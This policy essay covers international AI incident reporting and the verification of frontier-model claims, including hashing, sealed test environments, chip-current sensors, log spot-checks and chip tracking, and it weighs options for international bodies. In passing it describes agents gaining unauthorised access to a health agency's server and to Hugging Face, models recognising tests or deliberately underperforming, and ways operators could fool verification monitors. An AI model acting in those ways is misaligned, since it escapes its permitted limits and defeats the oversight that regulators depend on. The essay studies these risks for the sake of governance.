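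The Australian government has accepted all 18 recommendations from the country's review of the incident. They include considering a requirement to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents within a fixed time, Piper Alderman reports. The government will also consider a new offence of failing to prevent an AI system from doing serious harm, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Police had not opened an investigation into the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime.

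Prosecution can conflict with prompt reporting, because a company that might face charges will want its lawyers to read every report before it goes out, which takes time. HeadTopics says that companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. Annex 13 suggests how to allow both prosecution and prompt reporting, since prosecutors can bring a case after an air crash but should normally build it on evidence other than the safety investigators' protected records.

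### Who else could have known in August

Australia was the only country directly affected, but other bodies could have used the information.

| Recipient | What it could have received | Earliest date | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Panel | A summary of the case for its September brief | 12 August | It cannot demand information from OpenAI |
| A standards body | A report in a common format, to compare with other companies' incidents | Within days of 12 August | No such body existed |
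| A US–Australia channel | A warning from one government to the other | Soon after 12 August | OpenAI had no general federal duty to tell Washington |
| The US–China channel | Probably nothing, as the target was Australian | None | It was announced only on 25 September |

The Panel would have gained the most from hearing about the Medicare breach early. It published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in on 21 September, before the Australian government announced the Medicare breach. The Hugging Face agents were in a test of their hacking skills, whereas the Medicare agent had only been looking up health statistics. A second case from such a different task would have made the Panel's general warning about training methods much stronger. OpenAI could have given the Panel a summary without naming the agency or describing the flaw.

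A standards body would need comparable reports from several companies to be useful. It could then notice patterns across developers, such as agents trying to get around a refusal.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries agree on what counts as an AI incident, how serious one must be before anyone has to report it, and who should receive which details. Existing public databases rely on news articles, so they miss whatever companies keep to themselves. In 2024 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, proposed a definition of an incident based on actual harm, and called events that could plausibly lead to harm "AI hazards". China is not a member, but the World Internet Conference report, which researchers in Beijing helped lead, uses a similar definition.

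The Medicare breach shows how much the threshold matters. If the same agent had broken into a Chinese statistics website, the United States would probably not have warned China under the American proposal of 20 September, which requires a warning only when an incident threatens national security. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, which would also exclude this breach. Triolo thinks unauthorised access by an autonomous agent is a likely trigger, and by that test China would have received a warning.

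Triolo's threshold is better for learning from near misses, but it could produce many reports, even if most of the tens of thousands of cases that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating never touched a foreign system. One solution would be for technical staff to exchange short notices about every intrusion across a border, while anything that affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure would go quickly to the two leaders, as Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, recommends. Even the minor notices would need to be sent quickly. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its first use by attackers had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours.

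## How a state can check a claim without seeing the model

Australia could confirm OpenAI's warning by examining its own server. Claims about a foreign model are harder to check because the evidence is in the developer's data centres. Suppose the United States tells China that the developer of a new American model tested it as an agreed standard requires, that the model scored below the threshold for stronger safeguards, and that no American company has carried out a larger training run. China wants proof, but the United States will not hand over the model.

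According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN's Scientific Advisory Board thinks outsiders should be able to check how a developer trained a system, what the system can do and whether the safety tests were sound. The claims above roughly match that list. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says an ideal check would also protect both sides' most important secrets.

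In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six largely independent approaches to verification: security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the network, sensors that measure signals such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI with confidence, but they expect that a state could get around the technical methods until researchers make much more progress.

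### Checking that the tests took place

The simplest method is to use an evaluator that both governments trust. The evaluator runs or watches the tests and tells China only whether the developer followed the standard. METR and the AI safety institutes already do similar work, so this needs no new technology. But China would probably not accept an American evaluator. A neutral international body might be more acceptable, though it would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence services. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of third countries.

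Even an honest evaluator could receive a different model from the one the developer plans to release. A cryptographic commitment guards against this. It uses a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single number in the model produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the model from the hash. The procedure could work like this:

1. Before testing, the developer gives both governments a hash of the model's weights, and the evaluator gives them a hash of the questions and settings.
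2. During the tests, the developer's computers log every input and output. The developer then hands over hashes of the log, section by section.
3. An inspector chooses some sections at random. The developer opens them in a secure facility, where software checks that they match the hashes.
4. When the developer releases the model, the inspector compares its hash with the one from before the tests.

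Hashing is well established and takes little compute. But a hash shows only that a file has not changed since the commitment, so a developer that faked its log before hashing it would pass the check. The comparison at release also requires the inspector to trust the computer that calculates the second hash.

If the developer skipped or faked its tests, some of its staff would know. Under the whistleblower programme that Baker and colleagues outline, employees could confidentially read some of their employer's claims and would regularly meet the verifiers in person. They could report anonymously and might receive a reward. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, so a fraud would have many potential witnesses, though a company could still limit it to a few loyal people.

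On-site inspectors could watch the tests. Counting chips would do little to verify this claim, since a test uses only a tiny part of a data centre's capacity.

### Checking a score in a sealed computer

China may want to run its own tests, using questions the developer has never seen, before it trusts the score. A sealed computing environment would let it do so without getting the model's weights.

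One version uses Confidential Computing, a security feature that several chip designers, including Nvidia and Huawei, have built or announced. Both sides first inspect the program that will run the test. The developer then supplies the encrypted model, and the tester supplies encrypted questions. The chip makes the model and questions available only to that program, and a digital signature confirms that the result came from the program. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety evaluations of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology organisation.

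The pilot involved friendly parties. A rival government would have much more reason to attack the hardware, and the security record of such chips is mixed. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's versions of this and related technology. Some flaws can't be fixed after the chip is made. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million insecure Nvidia chips would cost about $120 billion.

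A small, purpose-built computer cluster removes the need to replace those chips. In our example, China would supply and run the machines, so it would know that nobody had tampered with the test. The machines would sit in a room within an American-controlled building. The Americans would search everyone who left, block radio signals and limit what the machines could send out, so they would know that the weights had stayed in the room. Baker and colleagues list such clusters among the things still to be built.

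The model is better protected when less information leaves the inspection room. A pass-or-fail result reveals almost nothing, but an inspector who sees a strange result will want to ask further questions, and each answer reveals a little more. An AI auditor could investigate freely inside the room, and the developer could then erase the auditor's memory. Baker and colleagues consider it unclear when AI agents will be reliable enough for this.

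### When the model behaves differently under test

A sealed test can show which model ran and what it scored, but not whether the model performed as well as it could. The Panel has warned that leading models increasingly recognise tests. A developer could also deliberately make a model underperform when tested, by using training data that plants a hidden behaviour.

Inspectors could use several methods to check whether test results understate a model's abilities. Inside the sealed environment, they could search the training data and code for signs of manipulation. They could also briefly train the model on the dangerous task, which can bring out an ability it was hiding. If the developer had committed to logs of the model's ordinary use in advance, inspectors could compare them with its test answers. This would expose a model that failed every hacking test but wrote working exploits for customers.

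These checks make deception harder, but they are not guaranteed to catch a model that consistently hides an ability. Baker and colleagues also separate proving a score from deciding whether the score measures the danger. The people who write the standard would still have to make that decision even if the sealed computer worked perfectly.

### Checking that no larger training run took place

To believe the claim about training runs, China needs to know what the declared American data centres have been doing and whether there are any undeclared ones. A state that wants to cheat will use whichever kind of site makes cheating easier to hide, so strict checks on declared sites are worth little if nobody looks for undeclared ones.

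For declared sites, an inspector can compare the work the chips could have done with the work the operator reports. In an invented example, a data centre with 10,000 chips running for 30 days supplies 7.2 million chip-hours. If an efficient operator would need 5 million for the declared work, 2.2 million remain unexplained. If the chips were Nvidia H100s running at 40% of their top speed, the unexplained time would be enough for about 3 × 10^24 operations, nearly a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

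The operator may have hidden a training run, or its software may just be slow. According to Baker and colleagues, workloads use anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of a chip's top speed. The accounts will therefore always have a margin of error, and an operator could hide a small enough run within it.

Sensors could narrow that margin. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that climate simulations and other heavy computing can look the same as AI training in a building's total power use, which makes that measure a poor guide. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, therefore measured the current flowing into a single Nvidia chip. He first recorded the current during permitted work, then used software to flag anything that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training that he hid in ordinary use, typically within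 three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

This is better than teaching software to recognize forbidden training. In earlier work that Kimpson cites, detection by such software fell to 43% for one unfamiliar disguise. But Kimpson's method depends on an honest first recording. When training made up 5% of the data used to set the alarm level, the monitor missed one kind of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Kimpson also used only one chip and a small model, and did not test an operator who keeps adjusting the disguise to evade the monitor.

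*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that would hash everything entering or leaving a data centre through its network connections, so that an inspector could later demand to see any part of it in a secure facility. Optical splitters would let the operator read every signal sent to the inspector and confirm that it contains only hashes. The gateway would not stop a secret training run, but it would make it much harder to get the finished model out through the network. Someone could still carry the model out on a disk, so guards would have to watch the doors.

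*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but that greater access, such as visits to data centres by inspectors, can often substitute for them. A lack of technology therefore does not rule out an early agreement, but it does make the agreement more intrusive, which is what rival states are least willing to accept.

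### The chance of catching a false log

An inspector also needs to know whether the operator's account of its declared work is true. Repeating a whole training run would be far too expensive, and two honest runs from different starting points end with different weights. Short stretches are easier to check. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) explains that a few training steps give almost the same result each time if they start from the same saved point and use the same data. The operator can therefore divide its log into segments, and the inspector can rerun some of them.

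Suppose the log has 1,000 segments, 10 of them are false, and the inspector rechecks 200 at random. It is easiest to calculate the chance of missing all ten. The inspector leaves 800 segments unchecked, so the first false segment escapes with a chance of 800/1,000. If it does, 799 of the other 999 segments are unchecked, so the second escapes with a chance of 799/999. Continuing to the tenth gives

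800/1,000 × 799/999 × 798/998 × … × 791/991 ≈ 0.106

The inspector has about an 89% chance of catching at least one of the ten false segments. If only one segment were false, the chance would be 20%. To have a 99% chance of catching at least one of ten, the inspector would have to recheck about 370 segments.

Rechecking 200 of 1,000 segments takes about a fifth of the computing used for the original run, which would be very expensive for a frontier model. Using shorter segments removes most of this expense. Nguyen and colleagues put the chance of detection at no less than 1 − (1 − s)^k, where s is the false share of the log and k is the number of checks. If 1% of the log is false, 200 checks give a chance of about 87%, however long the log is. If the operator divided the same run into 100,000 segments, those 200 checks would use only 0.2% of the original computing. The operator would have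 to save many more starting points, though it could delete most of them after the inspector had chosen which segments to check.

The calculation assumes that the log is complete. If the operator trained a secret model on chips left out of the log, all 1,000 segments could be accurate, and the inspector would find nothing wrong even by rechecking every one. The inspector therefore also needs chip accounting or sensors, which can show that work is missing from the log.

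It also assumes that the operator doesn't know which segments the inspector will choose. Nguyen and colleagues would choose them using a random number generated only after the operator has committed to the log. Finally, it assumes that rechecking a false segment always exposes it. That is doubtful, because other researchers have constructed false logs that pass such checks and take less computation than honest training.

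Inspectors are more likely to catch a false claim if they target their checks. For example, according to *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), rechecking one part of the model at each training step is enough to find out whether a company has substituted a different model. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested sampling the chips instead. Each chip would occasionally store a hash of the weights it was working on, and inspectors would examine chips at random. Larger training runs would be easier to detect because they use more chips for longer.

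### What exists and what is still a design

| Method | Claims it helps to check | State of development | Cost or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party evaluator | Tests, score | In use | Staff and access to the model |
| Confidential Computing | Tests, score | Pilot between friendly parties | About $120 billion if four million chips need replacing |
| Jointly secured cluster | Tests, score | Not yet built | A few small clusters, with guards from both sides |
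| Gateway that hashes traffic | All three | Design | A small team for a few months to build a demonstration |
| Rerunning segments | Training runs | Works on very small models | 0.2% to 20% of the original computing in the example above |
| Current sensors | Training runs | Laboratory test on one chip | Possibly millions of sensors, or fewer with larger errors |
| On-site inspection | All three | Long used in arms control | Inspectors and political consent |
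| Whistleblower programme | All three | Could start soon | Legal protection, rewards and regular meetings |

A serious limitation is that Nguyen and colleagues tested their method only on very small networks, with at most 500,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Llama 3.1 405B, the open model that the safety institutes tested in 2024, is about 800,000 times as large. The full method takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mostly because the inspector trains a second model for comparison. For a frontier model, only the spot checks would be practical.

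Research money has been scarce. Baker and colleagues found in early 2025 that most of the technical problems on their list received little or no work. They counted $4.1 million in 2024 grants for secure devices attached to AI chips, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for chip-based methods. They recommend starting with pilot projects, then having the best available security experts attack the results before mass production begins.

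Export controls could provide a useful trial of such checks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes tools for checking that American chips stay where the buyer said they would, and suggests that the same tools could later support an international agreement. It describes remote video inspection as relatively established. A newer idea is to time how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a very quick answer proves that the chip is near the server.

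### What nuclear inspectors count

The IAEA's inspectors check nuclear material, which is much easier to count. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the agency's rules, which require a nuclear site to list all its material, with the type, quantity, form and location of each item. Inspectors measure some of the material themselves and check whether the opening stock, plus arrivals, minus departures, equals what is there now. They pay particular attention to any shortfall near a "significant quantity" (8 kilograms for plutonium), which is roughly enough to make a bomb.

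The inspectors then compare the accounts with their own observations and with outside information such as news reports, trade data and tips from other governments. A state that falsifies its accounts therefore has to explain away evidence it does not control.

A state can protect secrets at its nuclear sites by asking for "managed access" under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA wider access. The state might cover equipment, switch off screens or limit which rooms the inspectors enter. In return, it has to let them see enough to judge whether it is hiding nuclear material. At a data centre, inspectors could similarly count chips and examine cables with the screens off. That would protect the model well, but the inspectors would learn little about what the chips were doing.

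A model is harder to count than nuclear material because copying it leaves the original in place, so a stolen copy doesn't create a gap in the accounts as stolen plutonium would. An encrypted model also looks like any other encrypted file, whereas nuclear material gives off radiation and can leave detectable traces in a room.

AI inspectors would therefore have to count chips, which are physical and hard to make. But the comparison with plutonium is imperfect because eight kilograms of plutonium are dangerous whoever owns them, while the same 10,000 chips could train a forbidden model or forecast the weather. There is also no AI equivalent of the significant quantity that would stay valid for decades.

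Krawec reviewed 24 of the IAEA's tools. She considers chip inventories hard to introduce soon because they need a central body with the power to demand them. A shared database of public information about AI models and chips would be much easier, since independent researchers could build one without anyone's permission.

### Hidden data centres

A state could obey every rule at its declared sites and train a forbidden model somewhere else. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, regard this as the weakest point of any agreement based on counting chips. Satellites can find most data centres with at least 10,000 H100s or similar chips, mainly because their cooling systems are large. A site with 1,000 chips uses the kind of cooling equipment found on hospitals and hotels, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre container.

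These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state actively conceals it, even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice. Even 10,000 H100s running at 40% of top speed would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about a month and Belfield's threshold of 10^26 in about ten months.

The best way to account for advanced chips is to track them from the factory. Few companies make them, so states could record where each new one goes. They would then only need to find the chips that already exist. Researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million of the about 20.2 million chips worldwide to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could trace most of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

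A million chips could still train a very powerful model, but only if a state gathered a large share of them in secret, powered them and kept everyone involved quiet. Builders, suppliers and electricians would be possible witnesses. National intelligence also helps, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from its member states. Together, these methods would probably catch a secret project on the scale of the largest American data centres, but they give much less assurance about a smaller one.

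### Falling compute needs

As better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a dangerous ability, thresholds will have to fall, and inspectors will have to find smaller sites. Some proposals already set very low thresholds. One of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would monitor any cluster with more than 16 H100s. A cluster near that threshold is far too small for a satellite to recognise.

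Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement can hold back any AI capability indefinitely. Verification, like Belfield's chip agreement, would mainly give defenders time. That time would help less against biological weapons than against cyberattacks, because vaccines and protective equipment take much longer to develop and distribute than software patches.

Whistleblowers could still report a project too small or too scattered for satellites to find, as long as it needed many people. Whistleblowing may also become less effective as AI agents take over more of the research. Baker and colleagues mention the more drastic option of limiting how many AI chips factories may produce. This would give governments more time, but it would probably also make computing more expensive for hospitals, weather services and everyone else who uses the same chips.

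## Whether an international body can work without the United States or China

Better verification tools are of little use if the states with the most chips refuse to let anyone apply them. The case for an international body has four premises, and the United States and China matter most for the third:

1. Some harms from frontier AI cross borders, so national rules alone do not protect a state.
2. Common standards and shared evidence reduce those harms more than separate national rules would.
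3. The states whose companies build frontier models would accept such standards.
4. Governments could build the body, and keep it current, in time.

### Harms that start abroad

Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council on 23 September 2026 that no country can contain the risks of frontier AI alone. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that the risks he named were catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. France, which chaired the meeting, argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

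Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, took the opposing view, saying that Americans' elected representatives would regulate on their behalf and that other governments should do the same for their own people (quoted in MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*). National regulation works for most harms. If a chatbot gives a child dangerous advice or a hiring tool rejects qualified applicants, the harm happens where the company sells its product, and a national regulator can fine the seller. Australia can partly address even the Medicare breach through its own regulation, because OpenAI does business there and the planned Australian law would apply to it.

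National law does much less against an attacker who does no business in the country, or against damage that no fine can repair. A pathogen that terrorists designed with a stolen model would infect people in well-regulated countries too. The premise therefore holds for a fairly short list of harms, mainly cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, which supports a body with a narrow remit. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told Stokel-Walker that countries should handle whatever they can themselves, and that the UN should concentrate on problems that cross borders, for example by monitoring AI incidents.

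### Whether common rules work better than separate ones

Nobody can test this premise directly, because no common standard for frontier AI exists. It also combines a claim about evidence with a claim about rules, and the claim about evidence is easier to defend. Suppose a fault in AI agents causes 12 break-ins a year, one in each of 12 countries. Each government would see a single odd event, but a body that collected all 12 reports could see a pattern, even if the countries had different laws.

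A more serious drawback of common rules is that every country that adopts them also adopts their mistakes. Separate rules let governments learn from one another. If the EU's compute threshold turns out to catch the wrong models, Australia can choose a different one. Negotiators may also agree only on what the least willing government will accept. A minimum standard that states are free to exceed would address that problem, but it would not help if the shared test missed a dangerous ability.

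The AI safety institutes' joint exercises and OpenAI's idea of compatible national rules both suggest a compromise in which governments use the same measurements but set their own limits. Sam Altman asked the Security Council for something similar: standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, a fast system for classifying incidents, and secure channels for warnings. Dario Amodei went further, proposing stronger verification systems and an agreement against using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*.

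### What Washington refuses and what it accepts

American policy has changed sharply. In March 2024 the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, and a few months later it co-sponsored one from China. In February 2025, three weeks after President Trump returned to office, the United States declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, which China signed.

The administration has since repeated its position at nearly every opportunity. Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025 that the UN would not dictate American policy on AI, according to a sympathetic account, the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*. In India the following February he said "we totally reject global governance of AI", as reported in The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. The vote against the Panel's members came in the same month. On 22 September 2026 Trump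 told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*

The administration gives two main reasons. The first is competition. Trump said that the country was leading China "by a lot" and would stay ahead, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*. The second is accountability. Kratsios wants sovereign nations to make decisions, not a global regulator. The accountability argument deserves some weight because voters can remove a legislature but not an international agency. However, it does not help Australians, who had an American agent in their health agency's server and cannot vote in American elections either.

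Still, Kratsios told the Council that the United States supports dialogue on new technologies, provided it does not "drift towards global governance", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He would limit cooperation to sharing best practices. Before the September summit with China, Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the UN, was open to narrow agreements between the two countries on the spread of algorithms, nuclear weapons systems and human control of military commands, according to Yeni Şafak's *US envoy warns against AI 'throttle' amid China rivalry*. The summit then produced the incident channel. A year earlier, Trump had offered the General Assembly an AI system to help verify the ban on biological weapons, and hoped that the UN could play a constructive role. The administration seems willing to cooperate when it can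 choose the partner and the subject, but not when other states could outvote it.

### What Beijing offers and what it leaves out

China's public position is nearly the opposite. At the same Council meeting, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for consensus-based global governance as soon as possible, with technical standards, better regulation and emergency measures, according to CNews's *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026), which relays a Politico report. He accused "certain major Powers" of seeking digital hegemony and warned that rival technology blocs would fragment standards. In May he had backed the Panel, the Global Dialogue and a central role for the UN, according to ECNS's *China calls for equitable sharing of AI-driven digital dividends* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight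 within a UN framework.

These statements commit China to very little. Consensus normally means that any participant can block a decision, so China could support a consensus-based system without risking a rule it dislikes. In October its foreign ministry also stressed respect for each country's digital sovereignty, Zaobao reported. That principle would be hard to reconcile with foreign inspectors in a Chinese laboratory. Russia's representative was more explicit, telling the Council that each state should decide on controls at national level, according to Xinhua. It will remain unclear how many binding rules China would accept as long as the United States blocks them.

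China has, however, founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed on 26 July 2025 (CGTN, 2026). Twenty-nine countries signed the founding treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November there were 38 founding members, including Russia.

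WAICO's legal status is less clear. China's legislature ratified the treaty on 6 November, Beijing Daily reported, and the foreign ministry said China was the first country to do so. Vesti.ru reported on 18 November that Russia's government had accepted it by decree. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, writes that the treaty takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree, so it may have confused the two. Iranian officials attended a meeting in Beijing that Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* calls the organisation's first summit. On 9 November, the Chinese foreign ministry was still talking about getting the organisation running, according to Xinhua.

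The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its aims include widening access to AI technology and promoting safe and ethical AI, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Members would share technology, align their national strategies and run joint research. The foreign ministry says WAICO will focus on practical cooperation with developing countries. None of its reported tasks involves testing frontier models or checking developers' claims, so it is closer to a development agency than to the IAEA. It may well be useful to Togo, which has no frontier developer to inspect but greatly needs computing and training. The United States is unlikely to join, and because Iran is a member, sanctions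 would make it legally difficult for American companies to share technology through WAICO.

| Question | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Rules made by an international body | Rejects them | Supports a global framework, by consensus |
| The Panel | Voted against its members | Voted for its members |
| Talks and exchange of best practices | Accepts | Accepts |
| Warnings to each other about serious incidents | Agreed in principle | Agreed in principle |
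| International organisation of its own | None | WAICO |
| Inspection of its developers by a rival | No public offer | No public offer |

The third premise is true of both the United States and China for contact and limited exchange of evidence, but for binding rules it is false of the United States today and unproven for China. American policy could change again after an election or a very serious incident. Even then, a formal treaty would need the consent of two thirds of the Senate, which rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999 although the president had signed it. The president could act alone to make an agreement sooner, but the next president could cancel it equally quickly.

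### How long founding a body takes

| Body | Starting point | Milestone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | President Eisenhower's proposal, December 1953 | Statute in force, July 1957 | 44 months |
| IPCC | World Meteorological Organization's congress sees a need for assessments, May 1987 | First report, August 1990 | 39 months |
| The Panel | Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | First report, July 2026 | 21 months |
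| WAICO | Chinese proposal, July 2025 | Treaty signed, July 2026 | 12 months |

The times are only roughly comparable because the milestones differ, and a signed treaty is a much smaller step than a working inspectorate. The bodies that started fastest also required the least of their members. WAICO offers help, and the Panel has no power to make anyone act.

Progress in AI makes even the faster times look slow. At the rate the Panel reported, a doubling every four to seven months, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would grow over the Panel's own 21 months by a factor of between

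2^(21/7) = 8 and 2^(21/4) ≈ 38

Over the IAEA's 44 months, the factor would be between about 80 and 2,000. An extrapolation over nearly four years is unreliable, but a test that negotiators wrote at the start of a process that long would probably be useless by the end.

A treaty can let its parties update its rules without a new ratification. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the parties can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The change binds every party after about six months. An AI treaty could update its tests and thresholds the same way. Six months is roughly one doubling, which is tolerable. The difficulty is political, because a government that dislikes being outvoted, as the United States evidently does, would have to agree in advance to accept votes it loses.

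Governments could also build on existing bodies, such as the network of AI safety institutes or the Panel. Tony Oweke told Stokel-Walker that any UN member can propose a new resolution without waiting for the review of the Panel in 2027 or 2028. He called winning over the American government and its allies "an extremely uphill task".

So the fourth premise is plausible for a body that shares evidence and methods, but doubtful for one with inspectors. Nobody knows how fast the dangers will grow, and how much delay matters depends on that.

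### What the other states could do alone

How much an international body loses without the United States, China or both depends on what it is supposed to cover. The shares below are calculated from the Panel's figures for 2025.

| Members of the body | Share of notable models made by members | Share of computing power in the largest known clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone except China | 67% | 85% |
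| Everyone except the United States | 45% | 25% |
| Everyone except both | 12% | 10% |

Not every notable model is at the frontier, so the last row probably makes the remaining states look stronger than they are.

The IAEA operated for 27 years without China, which joined in 1984, when the agency already had a working inspection system. An AI oversight body that included the United States could similarly start with most frontier developers and let China join later. Chinese open models would be a constant problem for it, since anyone in a member state could download one that had never passed the agreed tests.

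A body without the United States would have to put pressure on American companies from outside. Macron has proposed doing this by requiring companies to accept safety principles in exchange for market access. The European Union already does something similar through its AI Act, which applies to every company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever the company is based. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code of Practice. Meta refused but must still obey the Act.

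Conditions on market access have limited force because a company can stay away, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld a new model from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. Customers then lose the product and the regulator loses its influence. Barring a model from the market also has no effect if the company uses it only internally, and a model of this kind was mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. The conditions would therefore have to cover how the company behaves everywhere, as the duties Australia plans seem intended to do.

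The company's home government can also retaliate. In 2012 the EU began to include foreign airlines in its carbon market for flights to and from Europe. China forbade its airlines to take part without permission, and the US Congress passed a law allowing the government to forbid American airlines to comply. Despite having one of the largest markets in the world, the EU gave way and suspended the rule for intercontinental flights before the end of the year. AI could be even harder to regulate, because Europe can replace a foreign airline more easily than it can replace the best models.

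#### The landmine ban

Supporters of going ahead without the United States or China often point to the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. In October 1996 Canada invited other governments to return in December 1997 to sign a ban, and 122 did. The United States, Russia and China have never joined, but members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in the mines has almost stopped. The United States hardly used such mines for decades after 1991, although it sent some to Ukraine in 2024.

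Countries negotiated the Mine Ban Treaty quickly, partly because they did not wait for the major powers. A country that gives up its own mines protects its own farmers, whatever the United States does. But most states have no frontier models to give up, so Kenya or Norway could ban dangerous training runs without preventing any. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states also left the treaty after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which suggests that a ban without the major powers is fragile when one of them becomes a threat.

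The precedent does suggest that states could change what counts as acceptable. If a large group of them treated the release of an untested frontier model as irresponsible, banks and insurers might do the same. This would work slowly and mainly affect companies that care about their reputation abroad.

#### Trade measures in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is a better model for changing the behaviour of outsiders. Parties had to stop trading the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and later to stop importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Manufacturers in countries that stayed out therefore faced a shrinking market. The trade measures were an important reason South Korea joined in 1992. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after richer members had set up a fund to pay developing countries' costs. The fund probably made the threat of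 trade restrictions much more effective.

Two differences weaken the comparison. The United States, the largest producer, was a leading supporter of the Protocol from the start, so the trade measures never had to work against it. The chemicals were also easy to detect in products. The parties considered banning goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose would face the same problem on a much larger scale.

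The remaining states could do several useful things without anyone's permission. They could require prompt incident reports from every company that sells to them, pool those reports, fund shared testing, and write safety conditions into public contracts. The Netherlands and a few others also have some influence over chip supply. But the remaining states could not make a developer stop a training run in Texas or Hangzhou, or find out for certain that one was under way.

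### One body or several

Some doubt that a single organisation should be the aim. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* predicts a regime complex, a group of overlapping institutions with different members and tasks. Something like this is already forming. The Center on International Cooperation sees AI governance moving at three scales at once: coalitions of like-minded states, the narrow deal between the United States and China, and the UN's universal processes.

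Having separate bodies lets a government accept one part and reject another. The United States voted against the Panel's members but belongs to the network of safety institutes and has agreed to the channel with China. China is outside the network but supports the Panel. If one treaty covered all these functions, either government could block everything by objecting to one clause. Separate bodies also make it possible for one to fail without stopping the others. For example, a dispute over the Panel's budget would not interrupt warnings between Washington and Beijing.

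Having several bodies also has drawbacks. Companies and governments can choose the most lenient one, and small countries may lack the diplomats to attend them all. In 2024 the UN advisory body looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them while 118 belonged to none. Fu's warning about fragmented standards applies here too, though WAICO could add to the fragmentation if it wrote its own standards.

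Several bodies seem better than one for now, largely because the United States and China already take part in some of them and would not both join a single body. The bodies would work much better if they shared definitions. If the network, the Panel and the US–China channel all used one format for incident reports, they could pass on warnings without rewriting them. This arrangement would not provide verification, because none of the bodies has inspectors, and inspectors could enter American and Chinese data centres only if both governments agreed.
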